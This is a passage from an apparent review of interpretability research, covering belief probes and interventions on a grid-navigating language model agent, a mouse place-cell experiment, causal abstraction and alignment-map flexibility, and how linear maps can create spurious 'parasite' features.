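To compare beliefs with moves, Okcu and colleagues also needed to know what the agent wants. They fitted a value v to each state by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers preferences from choices. In their version, the agent is more likely to choose a move the higher the value of the state it leads to. The expected value of a move a under the belief q is

Q(a) = Σ q(s) · v(state reached from s by a)

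and the belief-action gap is the value lost by not choosing the best move under that belief:

R = max Q(a) − Q(chosen move)

A second quantity, I, is the value of being told the true state before choosing. The sum R + I is the average loss compared with an agent that always knows its state.

In a small example, an agent could be in cell P or cell Q and has two possible moves. The numbers are the values of the states those moves lead to.

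| True cell | Up | Right |
|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the decoded belief is 0.8 for P and 0.2 for Q, and the agent goes right. Going up has an expected value of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4, and going right has 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, so R = 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2. An agent that knew its cell would go up from P and right from Q, for an average of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8, so I = 2.8 − 2.4 = 0.4.

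Now suppose the decoded belief changes to 0.5 for each cell, while the values stay the same. Both moves are then worth 1.5, so the gap disappears and R = 0. Knowing the cell would raise the average to 2.5, so I = 1.0. R has fallen, I has risen and their sum has dropped from 1.6 to 1.0, although the agent makes the same move.

After reasoning, the mean gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, the value of I rose from 0.214 to 0.314, and the decoded belief became more spread out. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning makes the agent's moves more consistent with its beliefs without giving it a sharper estimate of its state. That may be partly true, but a vaguer belief is compatible with more moves, which probably explains part of the fall in the gap. Consistent with this, the gap before reasoning was 0.514 on steps where every probe was right and the decoded belief was narrow, but 0.316 on held-out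 states, where the belief was broad. On the held-out states, which are the fairer sample given the memorisation, the gap fell to 0.199 after reasoning.

The values add another difficulty, because if they describe the agent's preferences poorly, its moves will look inconsistent with its beliefs even when they aren't. Okcu and colleagues fitted one set of values to the moves the model gave when forced to answer at once, and another to the moves it gave after reasoning. On held-out states, the first set predicted 29.2 per cent of the moves, barely more than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and the second predicted 45.2 per cent. A gap that shrinks as the values improve therefore partly reflects how well the values fit.

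Asking the model directly gives simpler evidence that it can have the facts and still move badly. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly answered in a separate query that the way was blocked. Three cases only illustrate the point, and the model could have read the answer off the grid again. In a larger sample that tracked the model's preferred move during reasoning, the move changed 682 times. At least one of six answers about the current state (four about adjacent walls, one about the key and one about the door) switched between right and wrong at the same point in only 14 of those cases. The questions did not cover the agent's cell, so a revised estimate of its position could have caused some of the changes.

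### Edits to activations and edits to text

Both studies intervened to try to change the agent's move. Arghal and colleagues paired 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no optimal move in common. They copied activations from one run into the other at the tokens of the grid, at the changed cells only, or at the tokens just before or just after the reasoning. Copying activations at a single layer never changed the move in 456 runs, but copying them at all layers at once did.

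Replacing the activations at all layers is almost guaranteed to succeed at two of these places, so success there doesn't show where the agent holds a belief about its position. The final activation at the last token before the output determines the output, so replacing it makes the agent choose the other run's move. Replacing the activations at every layer for the grid tokens gives the rest of the network the same information as putting a different grid in the prompt.

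Copying activations is most informative at the end of the prompt, where the researchers decoded their maps, but the paper gives conflicting results for it. According to the main text, copying all layers worked only at the grid tokens and at the token just before the output, which would mean that it failed at the end of the prompt. According to the appendix, copying all layers always worked. If the main text is right, the model's moves don't depend on the activations that the maps came from.

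Okcu and colleagues edited the activations at the last twelve tokens of the reasoning. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, exactly as often as adding a random direction of the same length. Swapping in a few dimensions from another run never had the intended effect, but swapping in the full activations of all twelve tokens had it in 20.8 per cent of cases at the best layer. These edits targeted the choice of move. Neither study added a direction for "the agent is in this cell" to the activations, so nobody has yet tested the decoded position the way researchers tested the squares of the Othello board.

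Changing the written reasoning was much more effective. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence at various points saying that the model's second choice was the correct move. The model switched to that move every time when it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5 per cent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6 per cent of cases. Because the inserted sentence names the move, these results show that the model follows its own text, but are weak evidence of where it takes itself to be.

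In another experiment, which comes closer to that question, they combined the prompt from one decision with the start of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. The model gave the move that matched the borrowed reasoning a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67, and the move that matched its actual prompt about 0.13 to 0.17. This held even when they borrowed only the first tenth of the reasoning. In half of all decisions, the reasoning doesn't propose a move until at least 30 per cent of the way through, and the early sentences mostly describe the grid. The borrowed text therefore probably influenced the move partly by describing a different situation, including a position for the agent that contradicted the "A" in the prompt. Editing only the coordinates in that text would be a simple way to test this.

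### Why the edits may have failed

One possible explanation is that the probes decode a trace of where the "A" was, retained at the end of the prompt, but the network does not use it to choose its moves. Another is that the edits were in the wrong place. The grid remains available throughout the reasoning, which often states coordinates too, so later tokens can get the position from either without needing a summary at the end of the prompt. Arghal and colleagues favour a distributed code, in which many layers and tokens carry the position together and changing one of them has too little effect to matter. The Othello experiments give this some support, since edits there worked best when they covered several layers.

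Each reading predicts a different result. If the code is distributed, the move should change more often as an edit covers more layers. If the model does not use the position at the end of the prompt, no edit there should matter, even across all layers. If the edits were in the wrong place, the same edit should work at the grid tokens or at the written coordinates. Accounts of the all-layer experiment conflict on the effect of editing every layer, so the experiment would be worth repeating at the end of the prompt.

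Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found similarly weak steering in games, and argue that the choice between these readings matters less than it seems. They studied gpt-oss-20b and two larger models in games with hidden facts, such as an opponent's card or habits of play. The model has to infer these facts from a prompt that gives the rules and any moves so far. In four of five tasks, linear probes predicted the hidden facts better than the models' stated answers did. A linear predictor trained directly on the game information in the prompt predicted the opponent's habits nearly as well as the probe did, but it stayed near chance on the game's equilibrium (the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating). The models had evidently computed something about the equilibrium that is hard to get from the raw input.

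Adding the probe's directions to the activations moved the models' choices towards the intended ones in about 70 per cent of trials in the repeated games, where chance is 50 per cent. It had no clear effect on gpt-oss-20b in a poker game. Sobotka and colleagues respond that even if the true belief is spread over a richer representation, the model had an accurate estimate available when it chose and did not make full use of it. As evidence, they report that in about 95 per cent of the repeated games, the best reply to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play.

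This comparison is good evidence that the models play badly, but weaker evidence that they hold a belief they don't use, because it relies on the opponent's habits, the one quantity that the simple predictor could also estimate well. Playing the best reply to a plain count of the opponent's past moves would probably have earned nearly as much, and counting moves requires no access to the model's activations.

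### When belief and truth come apart

In both grid studies, the prompt states the agent's position, and a capable agent will usually move correctly from its true cell, so its believed and true positions give the same predictions on most steps. Arghal and colleagues chose a fully visible grid partly because the agent then doesn't have to keep track of hidden facts. This makes its competence easier to measure, but it also makes it harder to distinguish the agent's beliefs from the truth.

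One remedy is to give the model misleading evidence. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, gave models a full view of an 8 × 8 grid of ice and deadly holes, together with notes describing each cell as it was before some of the cells changed. When the changes came in clusters, GPT-4o, now an old model, died in 28.0 per cent of runs without the notes and 74.4 per cent with them. The notes clearly influenced its moves, but the study did not examine activations.

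The same approach would work for location. An investigator could train a position probe on ordinary grids, then add a note that places the agent in a different cell from the one marked "A". The two cells should call for different moves. Some models will follow the note on some trials and the grid on others. If the probe returns the noted cell when the model moves as if from that cell, and the marked cell on the other trials, it is tracking something that guides the moves. If it returns the marked cell every time, it is detecting where the prompt shows the "A". The investigator should apply the probe before the model has settled on a move, since its output could otherwise be based on the chosen move.

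A partial view would also help, because an agent that sees only its surroundings has to remember where it has been. Arghal and colleagues tried this by hiding every cell more than three cells away from the agent. The model retraced its steps, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. More reasoning effort did not fix this, and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, made most of the same mistakes. The researchers dropped the experiment because they could no longer tell whether an agent was navigating poorly or had no goal. Newer models may do better. For studying beliefs, though, an agent that gets lost is useful as long as its errors are consistent.

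*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of that kind. Agents with a 90-degree field of view explored several rooms and then drew a map on request. The researchers then moved or turned some of the objects and let the agents look again. The agents often kept the old coordinates even after seeing the new arrangement, especially when they worked from images rather than text. Because the false belief is known to be the old position, researchers could test whether a probe on the activations decodes the old position or the new one. Zhang and colleagues relied on the models' reports and did not decode activations.

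### Moving a mouse's sense of place

An experiment on mice comes closer than either grid study to changing a represented location and observing the result. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) trained mice to run along a two-metre virtual track. To earn sugar water, a mouse had to wait and lick in a reward zone that began at 160 cm. The trial ended if the mouse licked too often elsewhere or ran into the wall at the end of the track.

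The researchers recorded about 600 neurons per session and identified place cells by where on the track they fired. Identifying them this way resembles fitting a probe, since the labels come from the mouse's true position. The researchers then used light to activate a chosen group of cells for about a second each time the mouse passed the 105 cm mark.

When the researchers activated cells for the reward zone, the mice licked more at the point of stimulation, well short of the zone. When they activated cells for the start of the track, the mice did not lick more at that point, but they spent more time beyond the reward zone, as though they believed they had further to go. On average, only about 15 reward-zone cells responded to the light. As a control, the researchers activated a larger number of neurons that were not place cells and saw neither change.

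The two edits led to different errors, each roughly what you would expect if the mouse took itself to be in the other place. The screen showed the mouse's true position throughout, so that position alone can't explain the errors. A few of the reward-zone cells may have signalled reward rather than location, although Robinson and colleagues estimate that the light activated only one or two of these per session. The start-zone result doesn't have this problem, but it is less clear-cut because on some trials the mice stopped in the reward zone and didn't lick.

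A similar experiment on gpt-oss-20b would shift its activations from one cell towards another, leave the "A" where it is, and check whether the model makes the right move for the new cell. It would need at least two target cells that require different moves, and random shifts of equal size as a control. Given the failures so far, the shift should cover several layers as well as the grid tokens. It may also have to pass through the activations for the cells in between, because in the experiments on Llama's number beliefs, shifting activations along a straight line led to states that the model does not normally produce.

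## Untrained networks that pass the intervention test

In the grid studies, edits to activations rarely changed the agent's move, but an intervention test can also be too easy to pass. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) searched for a way to edit the activations of networks with random weights, and found one that made the networks respond as if they were running an algorithm for a task they could not do.

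### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction tests a whole algorithm instead of a single category. The investigator writes down the steps a network might use to solve a task, with a variable for each intermediate result, then checks whether changing part of an activation has the same effect on the network's output as changing the corresponding variable has on the algorithm's.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate the intervention test in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y and then adds z. The investigator runs the network on (4, 5, 6), records the activation thought to store x + y, and inserts it at the same place during a run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A probe could find x + y in an activation that later layers ignore, but swapping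 that activation would leave the output at 6.

Much of the later work uses a task called hierarchical equality, which psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. It presents two pairs of objects and asks whether the pairs are alike in being matched or unmatched:

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm computes two intermediate variables, "left" (whether x₁ = x₂) and "right" (whether x₃ = x₄), and then compares them.

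A network with four hidden units can run this algorithm when every input is 0 or 1. This design simplifies one by Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

u₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), u₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), u₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

output = |u₁ + u₂ − u₃ − u₄|, where 0 means "yes"

If x₁ = x₂, then u₁ and u₂ are both 0. Otherwise one of them is 1. An abstraction map, written τ, translates the network's state into values for the algorithm's variables, so it amounts to one bridge function per variable. In this network, τ sets "left" to true when u₁ = u₂ and "right" to true when u₃ = u₄. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i on the network and the matching intervention ω(i) on the algorithm,

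τ(network's state after i) = algorithm's state after ω(i)

For example, the input (1, 1, 1, 0) has a matching left pair and an unmatched right pair, so the answer is "no". The input (1, 0, 0, 0) has an unmatched left pair and a matching right pair, so the answer is again "no". Copying u₁ and u₂ from the second run into the first gives the hidden units (1, 0, 1, 0) and the output |1 − 1| = 0, which means "yes". The algorithm also gives "yes" when "left" comes from the second input, because then neither pair matches.

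Some groupings of states cannot serve as variables. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of total cholesterol, which has no definite effect on heart disease because one of its two components raises the risk and the other lowers it.

### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks rarely dedicate particular neurons to a variable. In one network that had learned hierarchical equality, a search for sets of neurons that held the variables "left" and "right" failed, but searching after rotating the activation succeeded. An alignment map φ is an invertible function that expresses an activation in new coordinates, so that the investigator can assign some of them to each variable. Distributed alignment search is a method for learning φ.

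1. Choose a layer, and decide how many of the new coordinates will stand for the variable. With 16 neurons and the variable "left", this might be the first eight.
2. Draw two inputs, a base and a source. Use the algorithm to compute y*, the answer for the base input when "left" has the value it takes for the source.
3. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer and apply φ to both activations. Replace the base's first eight coordinates with the source's, convert the result back with φ⁻¹, and let the rest of the network finish.
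4. Adjust φ by gradient descent to make y* more probable, while keeping the network's own weights frozen. The loss for each pair is −log p(y*).
5. Repeat the swap on new pairs of inputs. The share in which the network's top answer is y* is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The search for φ uses only the correct final output, not labels for activations. Unlike a probe, φ therefore can't succeed by using information that has no effect on the output. But the search can also find a φ that exploits how the rest of the network responds to unusual activations.

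In this task, interchange intervention accuracy has a floor of 50 per cent. Each pair matches half the time, so in a network that performs the task perfectly, swaps that had no effect would still give the predicted answer in half of the cases.

### Why an unrestricted map always works

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that meets five conditions:

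- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation that leads to it without a tie.
- The network is large enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
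- The network solves the task.

The first four conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds with probability one for transformers with random weights, if rounding is ignored. The third can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, though this seems rare in practice.

The proof turns φ into a lookup table. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and the possible inputs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let φ send the activation for input n to (n, n). Each coordinate alone then identifies the input, so τ can look up any variable's value from the coordinate assigned to that variable.

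If the first coordinate stands for "left", swapping it from source 7 into base 3 gives (7, 3). No input produces this pair, so the investigator can choose where φ⁻¹ sends it. If the algorithm's answer for this combination is "yes", φ⁻¹ can send (7, 3) to any unused activation from which the network outputs "yes". There are always enough of these, because activations close to one that leads to "yes" also lead to "yes". Doing this for every pair gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

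The network contributes very little to this result. It has to give each input a different activation and be able to produce each answer, while φ combines the variables. The network needs to solve the task only for runs without a swap, where φ and φ⁻¹ cancel out and the network gives its own answer. On this task, Sutter and colleagues measured interchange intervention accuracy only on runs with a swap. A network that can't do the task could therefore score 100 per cent, which is why the study's experiments can succeed on networks its theorem doesn't cover.

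Putnam (1988) made a similar argument about computation. He argued that if implementing an automaton only requires its states to correspond to a system's physical states, almost any physical system implements every automaton. A rock passes through a series of states, and someone can pair each one with the next state of any program. Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a real implementation must have separate parts for the parts of the computation, and must respond correctly to changes that never actually happen. Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that the new theorem is a stronger version of Putnam's argument, because the lookup table meets requirements of this kind. The matched network has a separate coordinate for each variable and gives the predicted answers after the swaps. Requiring causal structure therefore doesn't avoid the problem unless the map is also restricted.

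### Small networks with random weights

The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent can find such a map. To see whether it could, Sutter and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons on hierarchical equality, with each object represented by four random numbers. It answered more than 99 per cent of questions correctly. They then tried three kinds of alignment map:

- The identity map leaves the activation as it is, and the search looks for the best neurons to swap.
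- An orthogonal matrix rotates the activation, possibly with a reflection. Distributed alignment search originally used this kind of map.
- A reversible network splits the activation into two halves and repeatedly adds to each half a learned function of the other. Subtracting the same amounts in reverse order undoes it.

The algorithm that uses "left" and "right" aligned much better in the early layers than in the third when the map was a rotation, but it aligned almost perfectly in every layer when the map was a reversible network. An investigator using rotations would conclude that the third layer no longer stores the two comparisons separately, while one using a reversible network would have no evidence of this.

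In the first layer of a network with random weights, the most flexible map scored over 80 per cent in the best of five runs, at least three-fifths of the way from the floor to a perfect score. In the study's network, the activation at this layer is the 16 input numbers multiplied by a 16 × 16 matrix. A random matrix of this size is almost certainly invertible, so the activation is the input in different coordinates. The network has not yet compared anything at this layer, so the alignment map must have learned to make the comparisons itself.

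All three kinds of map failed on one algorithm, which copies the first object, x₁, into a variable and computes everything else in a single step. Accuracy stayed around 50 per cent, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. With 1.28 million training examples, the reversible network never exceeded 55 per cent, even on the examples it was trained on. With only 1,000 examples, it exceeded 99 per cent, presumably by memorising them.

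The trained network seems to make x₁ hard to recover. It gave each of 1.28 million random inputs a different activation, but some inputs with the same values of "left" and "right" had almost identical activations. In the third layer, the closest such pair was 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for the closest pair that differed in at least one of the two values. Among the raw inputs, the corresponding distances were 0.085 and 0.16. A map that needs x₁ has to magnify these tiny differences, and the reversible network probably lacked the capacity to do this.

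Geiger and colleagues (2025) cite the study as evidence that such maps are strikingly difficult to find, even with reversible networks. This is true only of the algorithm that copies x₁.

### When the true algorithm is known

Sutter and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between the maps, using networks they trained to follow a particular algorithm. Let P, Q and R stand for whether each of three pairs matches. One algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R", then checks whether either is true. The other computes "P or R", then checks whether Q is also true. Both always give the same answer. The researchers trained one network to store the first algorithm's intermediate results in its second layer, and another to store the second algorithm's there. They then tried to align both algorithms with each network. The table gives the approximate interchange intervention accuracy at that layer.

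| Algorithm the network follows | Alignment map | (P and Q) or (Q and R) | Q and (P or R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | Rotation | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | Reversible network | near 1.00 | near 1.00 |
| Q and (P or R) | Rotation | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Q and (P or R) | Reversible network | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Rotations identified the right algorithm both times, while the reversible network did not distinguish between the two. This is strong evidence against relying on a map as flexible as the reversible network, but weaker evidence for rotations in general, because the training forced the intermediate results into particular neurons, where even the identity map can find them. A network trained without that constraint may store them in a form that no rotation can separate.

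### Language models that cannot do the task

The second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of language models released with checkpoints from throughout training. In the task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, then says that Kristi gave something away but stops before naming the recipient. The model should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

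Sutter and colleagues assigned half the coordinates of a middle layer to this variable and trained each map on a million swaps. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. With a reversible network as the map, the algorithm aligned perfectly with untrained models of all four sizes. The models with 31 million and 70 million parameters still couldn't do the task when fully trained, but the algorithm aligned with them too, though less accurately than with their untrained versions. Training had apparently made the information harder for the map to extract in these two models.

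The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. A reversible network with eight layers scored close to 100 per cent at every checkpoint, including the one before any training, so its score cannot be used to tell when the model learned the task. The score for a rotation rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

A low score is not reliable either. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five versions of this model, trained from different random starting points, and found no good alignment for one that had learned the task. They suspect the search failed. In an untrained Pythia model, the loss stayed flat for thousands of steps and then suddenly fell, so anyone who had stopped early would have wrongly concluded that no map existed.

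### Maps that miss and maps that invent

These results create what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. If an investigator maps the activations of a network with a rotation, the map can miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, but a map that is itself a reversible neural network can construct a variable that the original network does not compute.

A linear map can miss a variable that a network uses, at least in small networks. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence as the vector's length, so one line could hold information about several occurrences of the same symbol. No rotation gives each position its own coordinates in such a code. But Geiger and colleagues (2025) know of no pretrained large language model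 in which researchers have shown that a variable with a causal role is stored non-linearly. Until someone finds one, a linear map is the more sensible starting point for language models, although *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps also join causally unrelated features into a false variable.

A flexible map can't show whether a linear one has missed something. In one experiment with the P, Q and R task, the linear map's score for "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" rose early in training and later fell in the last two layers, while the reversible network's score stayed near perfect. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the trained network may have first stored the intermediate results linearly and then switched to a non-linear form. This could be true, but the reversible network's high score is weak evidence for it, because the reversible network often scores above 80 per cent on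 untrained networks too.

### Testing maps on new inputs

A lookup table fails on any input it doesn't contain, so one natural defence is to test the map on unfamiliar inputs. In the main Pythia experiments, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely new names in the test data, the reversible network no longer aligned the algorithm with the untrained 410-million-parameter model. It still aligned the algorithm perfectly with the trained model, and a rotation did so reasonably well. The earlier success on the untrained model therefore depended on familiar names.

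In the hierarchical equality task, the map for the untrained network scored over 80 per cent even though every test used new random vectors, because it had learned to compare vectors in general. Testing on new inputs detects a map that has memorised its examples, but not one that has learned to compute the variable. With enough names to learn from, a larger map might pass the test on an untrained language model as well.

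Geiger and colleagues (2025) describe a more demanding kind of generalisation, in which the algorithm has to predict what the network will do. For example, if a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by computing "left" and "right", and can tell up from down, the child should also solve it with arrows. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate variables in language models and then predicted how the models would behave on altered versions of a task. For instance, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers may fail when the currency changes. The models tended to be right when the located variable took the correct value on the new input.

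This is a better test because the map has to predict successes and failures that it did not cause. An untrained network would fail it because it has no successes to predict. Investigators could still struggle to choose between two algorithms that give the same answers on every input, such as the two for P, Q and R. Their predictions differ only where the network makes mistakes, so investigators would need enough mistakes to compare them.

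### Restricting what counts as a representation

The investigator could also require more than a successful swap before counting a state as a representation. Geiger and colleagues (2025) list three criteria from earlier work by Harding: the state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the state must be capable of being wrong.

An untrained network meets the first criterion because each input has its own activation, but it fails the second because it doesn't perform the task. Reporting the network's ordinary accuracy alongside its interchange intervention accuracy would therefore expose these cases, but it would not help with a trained network that aligns with several algorithms.

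The third criterion is more useful for that. If the network computes "left", some of its wrong answers should occur when "left" has the wrong value and the other variables are correct. But as Geiger and colleagues note, someone can always write a more complicated algorithm with the network's mistakes built in. That algorithm would match the network perfectly, so nothing would count as an error. To say that the network has misrepresented something, the investigator has to prefer the simpler algorithm despite its worse fit.

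A stricter rule would limit the edits φ can produce. Suppose a circuit for hierarchical equality stores only "left" and the final answer. "Right" is true exactly when those two values are equal, so an invertible map can turn them into "left" and "right". But no part of the circuit holds "right" by itself. To change "left" while keeping "right" fixed, the investigator must also change the stored answer, by an amount that depends on the input.

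In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) work out which maps avoid this. They divide the coordinates into blocks, one for each variable. If a map changes coordinates only within each block and then rearranges the blocks, setting a block to a fixed value always remains a simple setting of one group of coordinates after the map. Any map that mixes blocks in another way breaks at least one possible abstraction, though it may preserve others.

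This rule helps only if the investigator already knows the blocks. If every neuron is its own block, the rule excludes most rotations, including the ones used to find the right variables in trained networks. If a whole layer is one block, the rule allows any invertible map of that layer, including lookup tables.

Geiger and colleagues (2025) prefer the permissive definition. On their view, every sufficiently large network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it in a minimal sense, but few of those algorithms explain anything. This view is consistent, and it explains why the lookup table seems like a cheat even though it gives perfect control. It also means a successful alignment alone can't support a claim about what a network represents. That claim has to rest on how well the algorithm predicts behaviour beyond the runs used to fit the map.

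### How flexible the map has to be

The other approach is to measure how complex a map must be for the algorithm to fit. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, maps made from reversible networks of one or two layers reached perfect alignment only as the model's training advanced. An eight-layer map reached it even when the model was untrained. In small networks too, simpler maps scored higher as training went on. Learning the task seems to put the variable in a form that a simpler map can extract.

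This suggests using the untrained-network control for alignment maps as well as probes. The eight-layer map scores almost the same on the trained and untrained networks, so its perfect score on the trained one is not useful evidence. For a rotation, the difference between the two scores is large. The comparison is most informative for maps that are flexible enough to fit the trained network but not the untrained one.

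There may be no map that can find the variable in a trained network but not construct it in an untrained one. If a network stores a variable in a complicated way, a map flexible enough to find it might also be able to construct it from random activations. Using an untrained network as a control would then be inconclusive, whatever the trained network does. The control also relies on a trained network being no easier to exploit than an untrained one. This is uncertain, given that the small Pythia models became harder to align after training.

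The control also provides no rule for weighing accuracy against complexity. Researchers argued over the same trade-off for probes and never agreed on one. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis because the rotation's results closely match Pythia's learning, but they say they can't justify this formally. Even the rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have been doing part of the task too. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise a trade-off chosen case by case.

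### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, agree that alignment is necessary but not sufficient. They don't fit an algorithm, and test only whether two networks solve a task in the same way. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is 1 if similarity can't distinguish the two cases, and 0 if a network is always closer to its own variants.

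The method was tested on transformers that were each built to run one of six known algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. Pairs of networks running the same algorithm scored high. Pairs running different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01.

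On the task with two names, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the two families use different components for the task.

Because the six algorithms are known, this method can be checked more firmly than most alignment studies, and it prevents a map from performing the task itself. But making the variants requires already knowing which parts of a network matter. Sun and Toneva also measure similarity by how well a linear map converts one network's activations into the other's, so two networks that store the same variables in non-linearly related forms could appear to use different algorithms.

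## Linear mappings that join unrelated directions

A linear alignment map can connect two things that the network keeps apart, even though it is usually too simple to do the network's task for it and so looks safer than a reversible network. *Parasite Features* demonstrates this with a rule that doesn't exist in English, in which the subject's gender decides whether the verb is singular or plural.

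### A neuron that affects nothing

Suppose a language model correctly chooses between singular and plural verbs, following "the key" with "is" and "the keys" with "are". In some layer, one direction controls this choice, so moving the activation one way along it makes the verb singular and moving it the other way makes it plural. If we add a neuron to that layer that takes the value −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, but has no outgoing connections, the model's output stays the same on every input.

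An alignment map can treat the direction halfway between the new neuron and the verb direction as a single coordinate. "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" have different values on this coordinate because the neuron records gender. Copying the value from the second run into the first moves the activation along the halfway direction, which also changes the part that controls the verb. If the move is large enough, the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The swap makes gender appear to control number, although the neuron affects nothing.

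*Parasite Features* names the parts of this trick. A discriminative direction separates two classes of input. Activations from one class lie above some positive threshold along it, and activations from the other lie below the corresponding negative threshold. A steering direction separates two classes of output. For example, the verb is plural whenever the activation lies far enough one way along it and singular whenever it lies far enough the other way. An alignment map has found a parasite feature when it uses a discriminative direction to move activations along a steering direction that is causally independent of the discriminative direction in the network.

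The definition leaves "causally independent" informal, but the study gives two conditions, either of which should generally be enough. The two directions may concern unrelated properties of the data, such as the subject's gender and the verb's number, or moving along the discriminative direction may not change the point at which the steering direction flips the output. The gender example is clear, but other cases require judgement.

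### Two coordinates and one swap

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, g for gender and n for number, and the verb is plural when n is positive. Both sentences have singular subjects, so n = −1 in each. The map's new coordinate is (g + n)/√2. Swapping this coordinate adds half the difference in g + n to each of g and n.

| Values of g | "Man" (g, n) | "Woman" (g, n) | "Man" after the swap | Verb |
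|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and +1 | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | undecided |
| −3 and +3 | (−3, −1) | (3, −1) | (0, 2) | plural |

The map is a rotation in both rows, and only the distance between the genders differs. At any other angle θ, the swap moves n by sin θ · cos θ times that distance, which is never more than half the distance. A rotation can therefore join the two directions only if the classes are far enough apart. *Parasite Features* proves a general version of this condition, which also requires that activations within each class be similar.

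More general linear maps escape the limit because they can read from one direction and write to another. Swapping one coordinate changes the base activation to

h′ = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w

where r is the direction that the map reads and w is the direction that it writes to. A rotation forces r and w to be the same. A general linear map only requires r · w = 1, so it can use r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1.5). The new coordinates are then g and n − 1.5g. Swapping g from −1 to +1 while holding n − 1.5g fixed forces n up by 3, from −1 to +2, and the verb becomes plural even though the genders are only two units apart.

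With 15 in place of 1.5, a tenth of that distance would be enough. But the larger factor would also magnify differences between sentences of the same gender, which shouldn't affect the verb. Whether a linear map works therefore depends on how tightly each class clusters compared with the distance between the classes. *Parasite Features* proves that, when the clusters are tight enough, an invertible linear map can join any discriminative direction to any steering direction that doesn't lie along the same line.

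### Verbs and carried digits

The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the activation, applies a linear map to two of the new coordinates and swaps one of them. The researchers trained these maps on Pythia-1b to make masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, using 400 pairs of sentences that all had singular subjects. On held-out sentences, the maps shifted the model's preference towards the intended verb more than rotations did.

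The contrast was less consistent in other models. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best linear map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, and the best rotation by about 8. In GPT2-medium, the factors were about 12 for the best linear map and about 13 for the best rotation. These figures measure how far the odds moved, not how often the verb flipped. Even so, a rotation that makes gender change the odds of a singular or plural verb by a factor of about 13 is misleading.

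The second task is more worrying because a researcher might believe the result. Llama-3.1-8B adds pairs of two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy, and an interpretability benchmark suggests that the model might store whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so swapping the carry variable from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. The slightly more general maps could produce this change reliably, but rotations could not. On its own, this result would look as if the more general maps had found a variable that rotations had missed.

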